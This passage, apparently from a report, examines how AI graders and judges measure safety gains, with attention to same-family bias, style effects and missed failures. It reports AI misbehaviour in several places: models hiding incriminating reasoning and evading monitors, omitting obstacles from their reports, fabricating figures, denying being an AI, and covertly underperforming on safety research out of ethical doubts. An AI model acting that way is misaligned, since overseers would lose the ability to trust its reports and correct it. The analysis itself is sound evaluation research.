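Other style changes can have similar effects. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies as stories, news reports or bullet points while keeping their meaning. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. But when the replies became stories, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate did not rise, but its false-alarm rate went from 12% to 18%. Bullet points slightly improved every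 judge's accuracy. A new model version that favours a different format could therefore look safer or less safe, depending on the judge.

### Graders from the same developer

None of these audits was designed to measure whether a grader favours its own family, but several included a grader and a tested model from the same developer. The clearest case is Llama Guard 3 in Wan and colleagues' comparison. Meta makes both this classifier and the two Llama models, but the classifier was not lenient towards them. It missed only three of the 48 successes, the fewest of the eight graders, and added 20 that the labeller did not count. The success rate it measured fell from Llama 2 to Llama 3 while the human rate rose, but the changes amount to about five replies in one case and four in the other, too few to mean anything.

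The HarmBench classifier was also built from a Llama model, Llama 2, and it missed 21 of the same 48 successes. The two graders erred in opposite directions on the same replies, so their training and definitions of harm probably mattered more than their shared origin. But every reply in the experiment came from a Llama model, so the experiment cannot show whether either grader would have been stricter with replies from another model family.

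Timm and colleagues' audit includes a more recent pair, GPT-5.4-mini grading GPT-5.5. It doesn't show how often the grader misses harmful replies from its own family, because the 100 randomly chosen GPT-5.5 replies contained no successful attacks. Human labellers at first counted five, all of which the grader had missed, but when people judged those five again without seeing the earlier verdicts, they decided that none was a success. The grader wrongly flagged two of GPT-5.5's 100 replies and none of Claude Opus 4.7's.

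An outside grader can also misclassify behaviour that is peculiar to the model being graded. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a judge based on GPT-4 often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. A Claude grader might have classified the behaviour correctly, in which case its higher safety score would have been more accurate.

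Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they report how often a judge's verdict could be changed on replies from different model families. The stock refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 8% of the harmful replies from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 26% for Llama 2 and 39% for Vicuna, a model built on Llama. The judge's verdicts therefore changed less often on replies from its own family. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often when a sentence presented the reply as course material. That sentence changed between 10% and 15% of its verdicts for each of the four models, with no sign of more lenient grading for Llama 2 and Vicuna. These comparisons did not match the replies for topic or severity, and the models that wrote them are several generations old.

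## Human checks of graders that score truthfulness and ethical conduct

Human labels are harder to get for truthfulness and ethics than for resistance to misuse. A labeller can tell whether a reply contains a usable phishing email mainly by reading it. To judge whether a reply is true, the labeller has to know the subject, and to judge whether it is ethical, they have to rely on a view of right conduct that other people may not share. A grader's verdicts on truthfulness and ethics therefore depend more on what the grader has learned.

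### Matching a key or knowing the facts

A grader with an answer key can mark a false answer wrong even if it would have given the same answer itself. For example, old church windows are often thicker at the bottom because glassmakers of the time could not make panes of even thickness, and glaziers often set the thicker edge at the bottom. Many people believe instead that the glass has flowed downwards over the centuries. If a test includes this question and its key gives the correct explanation, the grader only has to detect that an answer about flowing glass differs from the key.

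Without an answer key, the grader has to work out the physics itself. A commenter on Panickssery and colleagues' paper compared this to answering the question again and checking whether the two answers match. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so a copy is more likely than a different model to mark the answer correct. This can happen without favouritism, just as it would if a person marked their own earlier answer.

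When the tested model and the grader both repeat the myth about glass, the grader marks the false answer correct and the true answer wrong. A new version that has learned the correct explanation therefore loses a mark for giving it. The table extends this example to 1,000 questions, with a grader that is wrong about 100 of them and catches every mistake on the other 900.

| Version tested | Grader's false beliefs it repeats | Other mistakes | True failure rate | Failure rate measured without a key |
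|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 150 | 20% | 20% |
| New version trained on the grader's text | 100 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| New version trained on better sources | 0 | 100 | 10% | 20% |

For the old version, the grader passes 50 false answers and flags 50 true ones, so its errors cancel and the score happens to be right. The version trained on the grader's text appears from its score to fail half as often, although its actual failure rate is unchanged. The version trained on better sources does fail half as often, but its score is the same as the old version's. A grader with a complete and correct answer key would get all three rates right.

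A judge from another model family would help only where its false beliefs differ from those of the model it grades. Popular myths are common in the text that every developer trains on, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A person with a reference book is a better check on the myth about glass than a second model.

### Long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of factual claims, and each one is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. Suppose a grader checks each claim separately and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones. An answer with 30 true claims then has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, and an answer with 10 has an 18% chance. If a new version of the model only writes shorter answers, the share of answers flagged as containing an error could fall from 45% to 18%, even though neither version made any mistakes.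 Scoring the share of claims that are false avoids this problem, but it rewards a model for padding its answers with safe, trivial claims.

Google's FACTS Grounding test makes grading easier by supplying a document that the answer has to follow. In other tests the grader has to find errors unaided, and the form of the answer can sway it. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. When the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, GPT-4o reversed its choice between answers in 39.4% of cases. In a separate test, changing the length reversed 36.6% of its choices. The experiment tested preferences between answers, so it doesn't measure how often a grader misses a false claim.

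A judge's instructions can also allow an evasive answer to pass. *Not all judges are equal* describes a judge told to look for false claims about a certain topic. The tested model made no claims about the topic, so it passed on a literal reading of the instructions. "No comment" passes on TruthfulQA for the same reason. A new version of a model that dodges more questions will look more truthful unless the people checking it also record whether it answered.

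*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore research centre AICET, describes judges that approved nearly every output but still had high accuracy, because few of the outputs were invalid. A majority vote of several judges helped only slightly. It worked much better to treat an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it, though this method would still miss a false claim that every judge accepted.

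### Physicians as the standard

OpenAI checked the grader in HealthBench (2025), the set of medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues used, against physicians' judgments. The original grader is GPT-4.1, so OpenAI's scores for its own models are same-family grading. The grader decides whether an answer meets criteria such as telling the user to call an ambulance. For 29,511 of these decisions, from 3,671 conversations, two to five physicians also judged whether the answer met the criterion.

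*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical language models, used the physicians' verdicts to check a different grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B. It measured agreement with macro F1, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two. If 80% of the correct verdicts are "met", a grader that always answers "met" is right 80% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 0.44. Gemma scored 0.698 when compared with individual physicians, slightly higher than the 0.672 the physicians scored when compared with one another.

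A grader that agrees with physicians slightly more often than they agree with one another may seem to have reached the ceiling. Simple arithmetic shows that it can still be wrong quite often. Suppose each physician is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A perfect grader would agree with a physician only when the physician was right, which would be 80% of the time. A grader that agreed 70% of the time would beat the 68% rate at which physicians agree with each other, but it would be right only about 83% of the time. Human agreement is therefore a useful benchmark for a grader but a poor estimate of its accuracy. If the physicians shared an outdated belief, they would agree more often, and the grader could match them by making the same mistake.

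Human labels also do not make two graders interchangeable. *MeditronFO* compared the scores Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the full set and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on a set of criteria called Consensus, so no single correction would convert one grader's scores into the other's. A developer who changed graders between two releases could therefore report a gain or loss of several points even if the model had not changed.

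GPT-4.1 gave another OpenAI model lower marks than Gemma did on the full set but higher marks on Consensus. Only the higher marks are what we would expect if GPT-4.1 favored its own family. But this comparison covers a single model, and some of the gap may come from differences in the answers that each team graded. Pombal and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that GPT-5 overrated its own HealthBench answers by about four points. A check against physicians will miss this kind of bias unless it reports the grader's errors separately for each model graded.

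A grader can closely match people's overall preferences while disagreeing with them on many individual answers. When Chen and colleagues checked their three-model panel against people, the panel preferred the larger of two Llama models 66% of the time and people preferred it 63% of the time. The panel and people disagreed in 26 of every 100 comparisons, and the totals nearly matched only because those disagreements ran in both directions and mostly cancelled out. They might not cancel out for another pair of models, so matching totals are weaker support for a grader than matching verdicts on individual comparisons.

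### When people disagree about conduct

Agreement is calculated the same way for judgments of fact and judgments of conduct, but it has to be interpreted differently. When physicians disagree about whether an answer is medically correct, usually at least one of them is wrong, but there may be no further fact to settle a disagreement about whether a reply was too blunt with a grieving user.

Suppose 60% of people approve of a reply. Two people chosen at random would agree about it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A grader that always sided with the majority would agree with 60% of people, the most any grader could. If 90% approve, two people would agree 82% of the time, and the best possible grader would agree with 90%. A grader's agreement with people therefore depends heavily on how much people disagree about the test cases. Agreement of 65% would be excellent on divisive cases and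 poor on easy ones, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

A majority verdict also hides information that matters for a safety claim. If the share of people who accept a model's replies falls from 95% to 55% between versions, both versions still pass by majority vote. For ethical conduct, the share of people who approve is a better human reference label than a single yes or no.

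That share depends on who the people are. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which cultures differ widely, put them to a Claude Sonnet model both directly and as requests for advice, and compared its answers with data from 90 nations. Particular people wrote Claude's constitution, and a model trained on it may take on their outlook. A grader trained on the same document could take on that outlook too and so be badly placed to notice it in the model's answers, and twenty reviewers from one company's home city might also miss it.

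### Grading against a company's written values

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes ConstitutionEval, a multiple-choice test whose correct answers are meant to follow from a constitution, a written set of values. On a sample of 240 questions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the answer marked correct 94.2% of the time without seeing the constitution, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B did so 92.9% of the time. With the constitution in its prompt, Qwen reached 98.3%.

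The paper treats these results as evidence that the constitution determines the answers. Reading the document did improve scores, which supports that, but it added only about 10 correct answers out of 240. Models from different companies already agree on the conduct that most of the questions cover, so a high score would not show that a model had absorbed this constitution in particular. Choosing the right option from a list is also easier than behaving well in a conversation with no listed options.

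A grader that scores conversations against Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has to interpret it, because Anthropic relies mainly on cultivating good judgment in its models rather than giving them clear rules. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the document "a crucial part of our model training process". If one Claude model grades another against the constitution, the document that sets the standard may also have shaped both models. A high score then means that the graded model's conduct conforms to Anthropic's values as a Claude model interprets them. That is useful to know, especially for a developer checking whether its training worked, but people who reject some of those values would need a different test.

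Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *SpecEval* that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules according to the developer's own judge. They split published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each statement. When one model from each company graded its own replies, Anthropic's model passed 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These figures are a poor guide to which company's models behave best, because the rules differed by company. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about an earlier chatbot called Sparrow.

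The scores were similar when Ahmed and colleagues averaged verdicts from a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini judge. This is mild evidence against strong family favouritism, though each company's own judge still supplied a third of the average. The similarity doesn't show that the verdicts were right. Under one OpenAI rule, the model should help prevent imminent harm, but also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one example, the judges failed every reply because each explained how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues found this by reading the judges' explanations, and concluded that the rule's wording was partly at fault and that the low scores were misleading.

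Another OpenAI rule is that refusals should be about one sentence long and shouldn't preach. GPT models did well on it, while Claude models often failed because their refusals were long and sometimes sounded judgmental. Some readers would prefer the short refusal and others the long explanation. A grader that applies the rule correctly measures how well a model matches OpenAI's preferred style, so a gain on this rule may have little to do with ethics.

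Pooling many judges does not fully solve this. *EigenBench* (2025) has a group of models judge one another against a constitution and gives more weight to the models that score well. This assumes that models that follow the constitution more closely are also better at judging whether others do. But the weighting can amplify a family's preference for its own models. Suppose two related models each give 40% of their approval to themselves, 40% to each other and 20% to an outsider, while the outsider gives each of them 30% and itself 40%. A plain average of the three judges gives the outsider 26.7%. If each model's share also becomes its weight as a judge, the outsider's share settles at 25%. The change is small, but it favours the family whether or not its reading of the constitution is better.

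### The test of Claude against its constitution

The clearest outside evidence of a gain in conduct comes from a test of how often Claude models break their constitution. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers divided the document into 205 rules and found that the violation rate fell in newer models, from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 to about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

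Although the researchers were independent of Anthropic, Claude models carried out most of the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 helped turn the constitution into rules and played the user in conversations of up to 30 turns, trying to provoke violations. A judge model scored each transcript on 38 dimensions and flagged the suspicious ones. Several copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 then read each flagged transcript alongside the constitution and classed it as a violation, a borderline case or a false alarm. A second round settled the borderline cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the results. Humans spot-checked flagged and unflagged transcripts, which can catch gross errors but does not measure what share of each model's violations the graders detect.

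| Model tested | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed violations | Violation rate | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 15.0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 7.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 4.4% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 2.9% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 2.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 12.4% | 45% |
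| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 15.0% | 58% |

The confirmation rates in the last column are a reason for caution. The Claude reviewers confirmed 41% of the flags against Sonnet 4, 20% of those against Sonnet 4.6 and 58% of those against GPT-5.2. More of the flags against Sonnet 4.6 may have been false alarms, or the reviewers may have been more lenient towards the newest model in their family. At Sonnet 4's confirmation rate, Sonnet 4.6's violation rate would double to about 4%. The researchers' detailed account of the review stage gives different counts of confirmed violations, 27 for Sonnet 4 and two for Sonnet 4.6.

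The evidence still supports a large improvement under this test, but not the exact figure of 2%. The share of transcripts flagged before any review fell from 37% to 10%. For the two models to be equally bad, the graders' sensitivity would have to be nearly eight times lower for Sonnet 4.6 than for Sonnet 4. The largest contrast Li reported between two coding agents, 98% against 31%, is about threefold. A threefold difference in sensitivity here would put Sonnet 4.6's true rate at about 6%, still well below Sonnet 4's 15%. Chance adds uncertainty too, since four violations in 205 transcripts are compatible with a measured rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

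A second test helps to separate real conformity from favouritism. The researchers used a similar Claude-based process to check models against OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec. The violation rate was 11.7% for GPT-4o, 5.1% for GPT-5, 3.6% for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning, and 5.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude graders therefore found a similar improvement in another company's models, and scored GPT-5.2 slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on OpenAI's rules. The difference is only four violations in 197 transcripts each, too small to rank the two models, but there is no sign that the graders always put Claude first.

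Some of the violations were disagreements between companies about how a model should behave. When a user asked about its instructions, Sonnet 4.6 revealed that a business had told it to use sympathetic language to retain customers. OpenAI's rules prohibit this disclosure, but the researchers judged that Claude's constitution favours it. Suppose that 45% of people approve of such disclosures and 55% prefer a polite refusal. If a new version discloses in 80 of 100 cases instead of 40, its score from a grader that passes every disclosure and fails every refusal rises from 40% to 80%, while human approval falls from 51% to 47%.

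Graders can also penalise good conduct even when they use the right document. In one conversation, a business had told GPT-5.2 not to give mental-health guidance, but a user revealed suicidal thoughts and had pills nearby. GPT-5.2 directed the user to a crisis line. The grading process gave the reply the maximum score for admirable conduct but also recorded a violation of the business's instructions, even though the constitution puts the user's safety first in such cases. Most people would probably call this a grading error, and it resembles the CPR verdicts in Ahmed and colleagues' audit.

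Most of the remaining Claude violations came from conflicting instructions. In four of the seven by Opus 4.6, a business had given it a human persona and it denied being an AI to a user who asked. The constitution tells Claude to follow businesses' instructions within limits, but also never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Because violations are this rare, a grader's interpretation of one rule can change the score by more than half. If a grader gave more weight to the business's instructions and cleared all four, the rate for Opus 4.6 would fall from 2.9% to 1.3%.

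The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers looked for violations. Another method searched for single prompts likely to make the models break any of 55 of the most important rules. It found 101 confirmed violations for Sonnet 4.5 and 106 for Sonnet 4.6. The search concentrates on whatever works best against each model, so these counts are not violation rates. But they show that the newer model still had weaknesses that the conversations had mostly missed, and 72% of its violations involved fabricated information.

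In one example, a prompt required Sonnet 4.6 to conclude that someone should save $154.47 a month. The model correctly calculated $132.42, then gave the required figure and justified it with an invented adjustment that would have added less than a dollar. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this failure, whatever they think of Anthropic's values. Human reviewers could check many of the fabrications the same way, but they would need to agree on a standard before judging the cases about personas and confidential instructions.

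### The judge's own character

A judge and a tested model may share a character as well as a family. Developers train a model's character, meaning its dispositions and values, and a judge may apply its own character when grading. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, tested this by having models trained to have different characters grade the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Sharing a family with the model that wrote a story did not help a judge recognise that model's character.

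The weak favouritism is reassuring for before-and-after comparisons. The judge's character also affects its scores, which is another reason to use the same judge both times. Even replacing last year's Claude judge with this year's could create a false gain or loss, because Anthropic may have changed the character training in between.

The result also limits what a judge from another family can add. If two companies train their models towards similar ideals of caution or tact, the models may agree on verdicts that much of the public would dispute. A developer could get more varied verdicts by giving two models from one family different characters than by using two similar rivals. However, Garg used stories, and favouritism could be stronger when a judge has to decide whether a model lied to a user or overstepped its authority. A difference between two judges also does not show which is closer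 to human opinion.

### Where human labels matter most

Confirming a gain on short factual questions takes the fewest new human labels when the answer key is sound, because people can check the key once and reuse it for every later version of the model. If the model answers in its own words, people should also check a sample of the grader's decisions about whether those answers match the key.

Checking the truthfulness of long answers takes more human work, and the reviewers need expertise or good sources. They have to check claims that the grader accepted as well as those it flagged, because the grader won't flag an error that it shares with the model it grades. In the example of the 1,000 questions, people who reviewed only the flagged answers would have cleared the true answers among them but found none of the myths. Disagreement between judges from different families can help reviewers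 decide where to look first, but they also need to check a random sample of the claims on which all the judges agreed.

Gains in ethical conduct most need checking against human labels, particularly where companies or members of the public disagree about what a model should do. A few specialists cannot settle such cases, so the labels have to come from enough people, with varied enough backgrounds, to show how opinion is divided. Some contested topics, such as political even-handedness, which Anthropic also tests with model graders, would need reviewers chosen to represent several sides.

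For the constitution test, human labels would be most useful for the transcripts that nobody flagged (126 for Sonnet 4 and 185 for Sonnet 4.6). If people found 10 violations in these Sonnet 4.6 transcripts and none in the Sonnet 4 ones, Sonnet 4.6's violation rate would rise from 2% to about 7%, and the reported gain would shrink from 13 points to about 8. One person could read all 311 transcripts in about 52 hours, at ten minutes each.

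## What developers report about their own grading

Outsiders ran the test of Claude against its constitution, but most claims that a new model is safer come from its developer, usually in the system card or model card published with it. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* that its own models grade Claude's responses on topics such as self-harm, "with human review as an additional check for accuracy". That wording doesn't specify how many responses people review or how often they overrule the grader.

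Other developers reveal less about the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on many safety tests, but doesn't name the grader in describing the jailbreak tests or the tests of replies to harmful requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that its results come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red teaming.

| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
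|---|---|---|---|
| Reported change | Somewhat more honest than earlier models | More robust to jailbreaks and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | A rise or fall in each safety score |
| Grader | Claude Mythos 5, a relative | Not named for the tests above | Automated |
| Part played by people | Review of some model-graded safety tests | Wrote some of the attacks | None in the listed results |
| Form of the results | Averages with 95% confidence intervals | Success rates, with 95% intervals on fixed jailbreak prompts | Change from an earlier model |

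Google DeepMind reports absolute changes, which has the advantage that a constant rate of false alarms cancels out. But a reader who sees only a two-point fall can't tell whether failures dropped from 4% to 2% or from 40% to 38%. The company refers readers to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its evaluation methods, so they also need that document to interpret a score.

### OpenAI's comparisons with older models

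OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers shouldn't compare a new score with one from an old card. It therefore prints scores for older models beside the new ones. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench results nineteen days after publishing the model's card, because it had configured the test wrongly.

The choice of test questions can exaggerate a gain even if the grader is perfect. OpenAI got its fixed jailbreak prompts from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and the company says it expected those earlier models to score lower. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 possible attacks, and 500 of those attacks work on both. If the test uses only the 1,000 attacks that broke the older model, that model fails all of them and the newer one fails half, so the newer one wrongly appears far more robust.

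Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show that Astra did not simply learn to recognise particular attacks, but Astra still had the advantage of facing attacks aimed at its predecessors. Astra also improved on the multi-turn tests, which are a fairer comparison because the attacker adjusts its strategy to whichever model it faces.

On indirect prompt injection, where text in a web page or email tries to redirect an agent, OpenAI reports that the success rate of Astra's defences rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The grader can't have raised many false alarms, because wrongly flagging 1% of safe responses would have limited even a flawless model to about 99%. Its false-alarm rate on Astra must have been about 0.2% or less. But the grader could have missed any number of successful attacks, since one that never flagged anything would have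 given Astra 100%.

Undetected misbehaviour matters most for OpenAI's broadest claim about alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

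If the monitor relied on that written reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. Suppose it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 70% of Astra's. Ignoring false alarms, a halving of flags would then mean that serious misbehaviour fell by about 36%. If the monitor caught only 45% of Astra's, serious misbehaviour would not have fallen at all. OpenAI observed the evasion mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade, so a drop that large in ordinary work is possible but far from established.

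OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that the new Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Inside Anthropic's behavioural audit

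Anthropic publishes enough about its automated audit for readers to work out what a score could mean. The audit in the Claude Mythos Preview card used about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions, two per scenario. An investigator model ran the sessions, and a judge model scored the transcripts on about 30 traits. The later audit of Mythos 5.1 also used an investigator model and a judge model in these roles.

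*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of that part of the card, lists Mythos Preview's average scores as about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for compliance with deception, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

Very different sets of transcripts could produce an average of 1.4. If 40% of the sessions scored 2 and the rest scored 1, the model had many trivial lapses and no serious ones. The average would be about the same if 100 of the 2,300 sessions scored 10 and the rest scored 1. An average can therefore improve while the worst behaviour gets worse. This matters particularly for this model because Anthropic called it the "best-aligned of any model that we have trained to date", but also warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning.

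With 2,300 sessions, chance has little effect on the average. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.05 points either side of the average. That assumes the sessions are independent, but two sessions from one scenario probably resemble each other. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be about 22% wider, or 0.06 points either side.

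The judge's bias could easily be larger than that. Mythos 5.1 scored transcripts 0.1 points more leniently when they were labelled as Claude's. An average of 1.4 is only 0.4 points above the lowest possible score, so a shift of 0.1 would remove a quarter of the measured misalignment. The effect on an audit might be smaller, since a judge can't lower the score of a transcript that already has a 1. Any leniency would act on the minority of transcripts with visible faults, which determine the result.

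According to the summary, the audit found no evidence that the models favoured themselves, because the trends were consistent whichever of two investigators ran the sessions. This is useful evidence about the investigators, since the trends should have differed if one had been gentler with models from its own family. But changing the investigator doesn't test the judge that grades the transcripts. If the same judge graded both sets and missed the same faults in each, the trends would agree and both would be wrong.

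### One claim from card to card

In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most aligned model on "essentially all available measures". In July, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the behavioural audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a range of measures. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1, though somewhat more honest than its predecessors, was slightly worse than an Opus model on overall misaligned behaviour.

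The regression is mild evidence in the audit's favour. Mythos 5 graded its direct successor and did not give it the best overall score, so it can't simply be rating each new model in its family above the last. It could still have a small bias toward its successor, in which case the true regression was larger than reported.

A reader can't safely join these results into one trend. Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, the audit grew from about 1,150 scenarios to about 2,100. The judge almost certainly changed as well, since Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until June. Small biases could also add up. Suppose five successive models are equally well aligned, but the judge on each of the last four cards favours the newest model over its predecessor by 0.1 points. Adding the reported gains would then show a 0.4-point improvement that never happened. Having one judge regrade all five models on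 the same scenarios would prevent this accumulation, but it would not remove that judge's own biases.

A single gain is real only if the judge has not become much worse at spotting the new model's failures. As an invented example, suppose the average score for misaligned behaviour was 1.8 for the older model and 1.4 for the new one, with every misaligned session scoring 7 and every other session scoring 1. The judge then found about 307 misaligned sessions for the older model and 153 for the new one. If the new model had really misbehaved as often as the old one, the judge must have missed 154 misaligned sessions, or one in 14 of those it scored as clean. Someone who read 50 of the clean-scored transcripts at random should find three or four misaligned ones, provided they could recognise the misbehaviour.

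The model must also behave in the test as it would elsewhere. The unofficial summary reports that signs that the model suspected a test rose by about 30% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, though it attributes this more to how refusals were phrased than to changed reasoning. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, even a human grader would record a gain that doesn't appear in ordinary use.

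Finally, the audit must not have become a training target. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety evaluations inform the focus of the company's next round of safety training and research. This is a sensible use, but it makes later scores less independent. If the judge repeatedly penalises one kind of flattery, researchers will train against that kind, and the kinds the judge misses will get less attention. The score can then improve faster than the behaviour, even if no model trains directly on the judge's verdicts.

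Anthropic also asked Claude to check its work for a June 2026 system card, which includes a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". A model reviewer could catch a summary that overstates the results or omits an awkward finding, which people might miss in such a long document. Its approval is much weaker evidence that the grading was right than that the summary is accurate, because a Claude reviewer may share the judge's blind spots.

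### Advice to others

Anthropic recommends stricter grading practices to outside researchers than those described in its own cards. In guidance for a grant programme on user wellbeing, it tells applicants to calibrate graders against human experts and report the level of agreement. It also suggests that they "consider using a different LLM for scoring" from the ones they test, and that they read a sample of transcripts by hand.

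Using Mythos 5 to judge Mythos 5.1 technically follows the second suggestion, since they are different models, but the judge still comes from the same family. The more useful part of the advice is to report the judge's agreement with experts, ideally for each model compared. The company says in general terms that people review some graded responses, without giving agreement figures.

Anthropic follows its own guidance on simulated users, which tells applicants to be explicit about how these users may differ from real ones. When a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within a range associated with harmful manipulation, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test had measured influence on simulated people. The audit's sessions also rely on simulated users, so its favourable results call for the same caution.

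*Building strong safety evaluations* explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. In one of its examples, a user who means no harm asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. The grader has to know the right dose to judge whether the answer was safe, so a safety score can depend on the same factual knowledge as a truthfulness score.

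OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) recommends using several kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which an auditor actively looks for bad behaviour. Agreement between these methods is stronger evidence than a gain on one of them, because a model is less likely to have been tuned to all three. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if related models grade all three and miss the same things.

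### Claude's reports on its own conversations

Anthropic has taken same-family grading furthest in its monitoring of users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Because the model has already processed the conversation, this step adds little computation: under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

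Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They scored it against "a stronger prompted classifier", a more capable model instructed to spot misuse. The figures therefore measure how often the two models agree, not what share of harmful conversations either would catch by human standards.

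Suppose the classifier catches 80% of all harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. Self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations the classifier flags, which is about 62% of all harmful ones. It might catch all of the 20% that the classifier misses, or none of them, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. If the two models tend to miss the same conversations, it will be near the bottom of that range.

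Claude probably shares some blind spots with its teacher, Claude Mythos Preview. According to 凤凰网, Mythos Preview wrote the example assessments from which Claude learned the task, and later training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to its teacher's. 凤凰网 also reports a more encouraging result. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model still caught at least 80% of the fraud cases, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden topics.

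The 1% false-positive rate also needs careful interpretation. If the classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. Only about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's, but some of the rest could be real misuse that the classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, and 凤凰网 reports that one business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. This is strong evidence that the system works for finding misuse worth investigating, because people can check what it finds.

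The number of violations a model catches would be a poor measure of whether misuse is rising or falling. 凤凰网 reports that in tests on four sizes of model, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. If a company replaced the smallest model with the largest, its count of violations could rise sixfold even if users behaved the same.

The system was also much less effective when it blocked conversations in real time. It reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages triggered a block and try again. Anthropic runs it in the background instead.

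### Graders that may not do their best

The calculations so far assume that a grader's mistakes are honest, but a recent finding gives some reason to test that assumption. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

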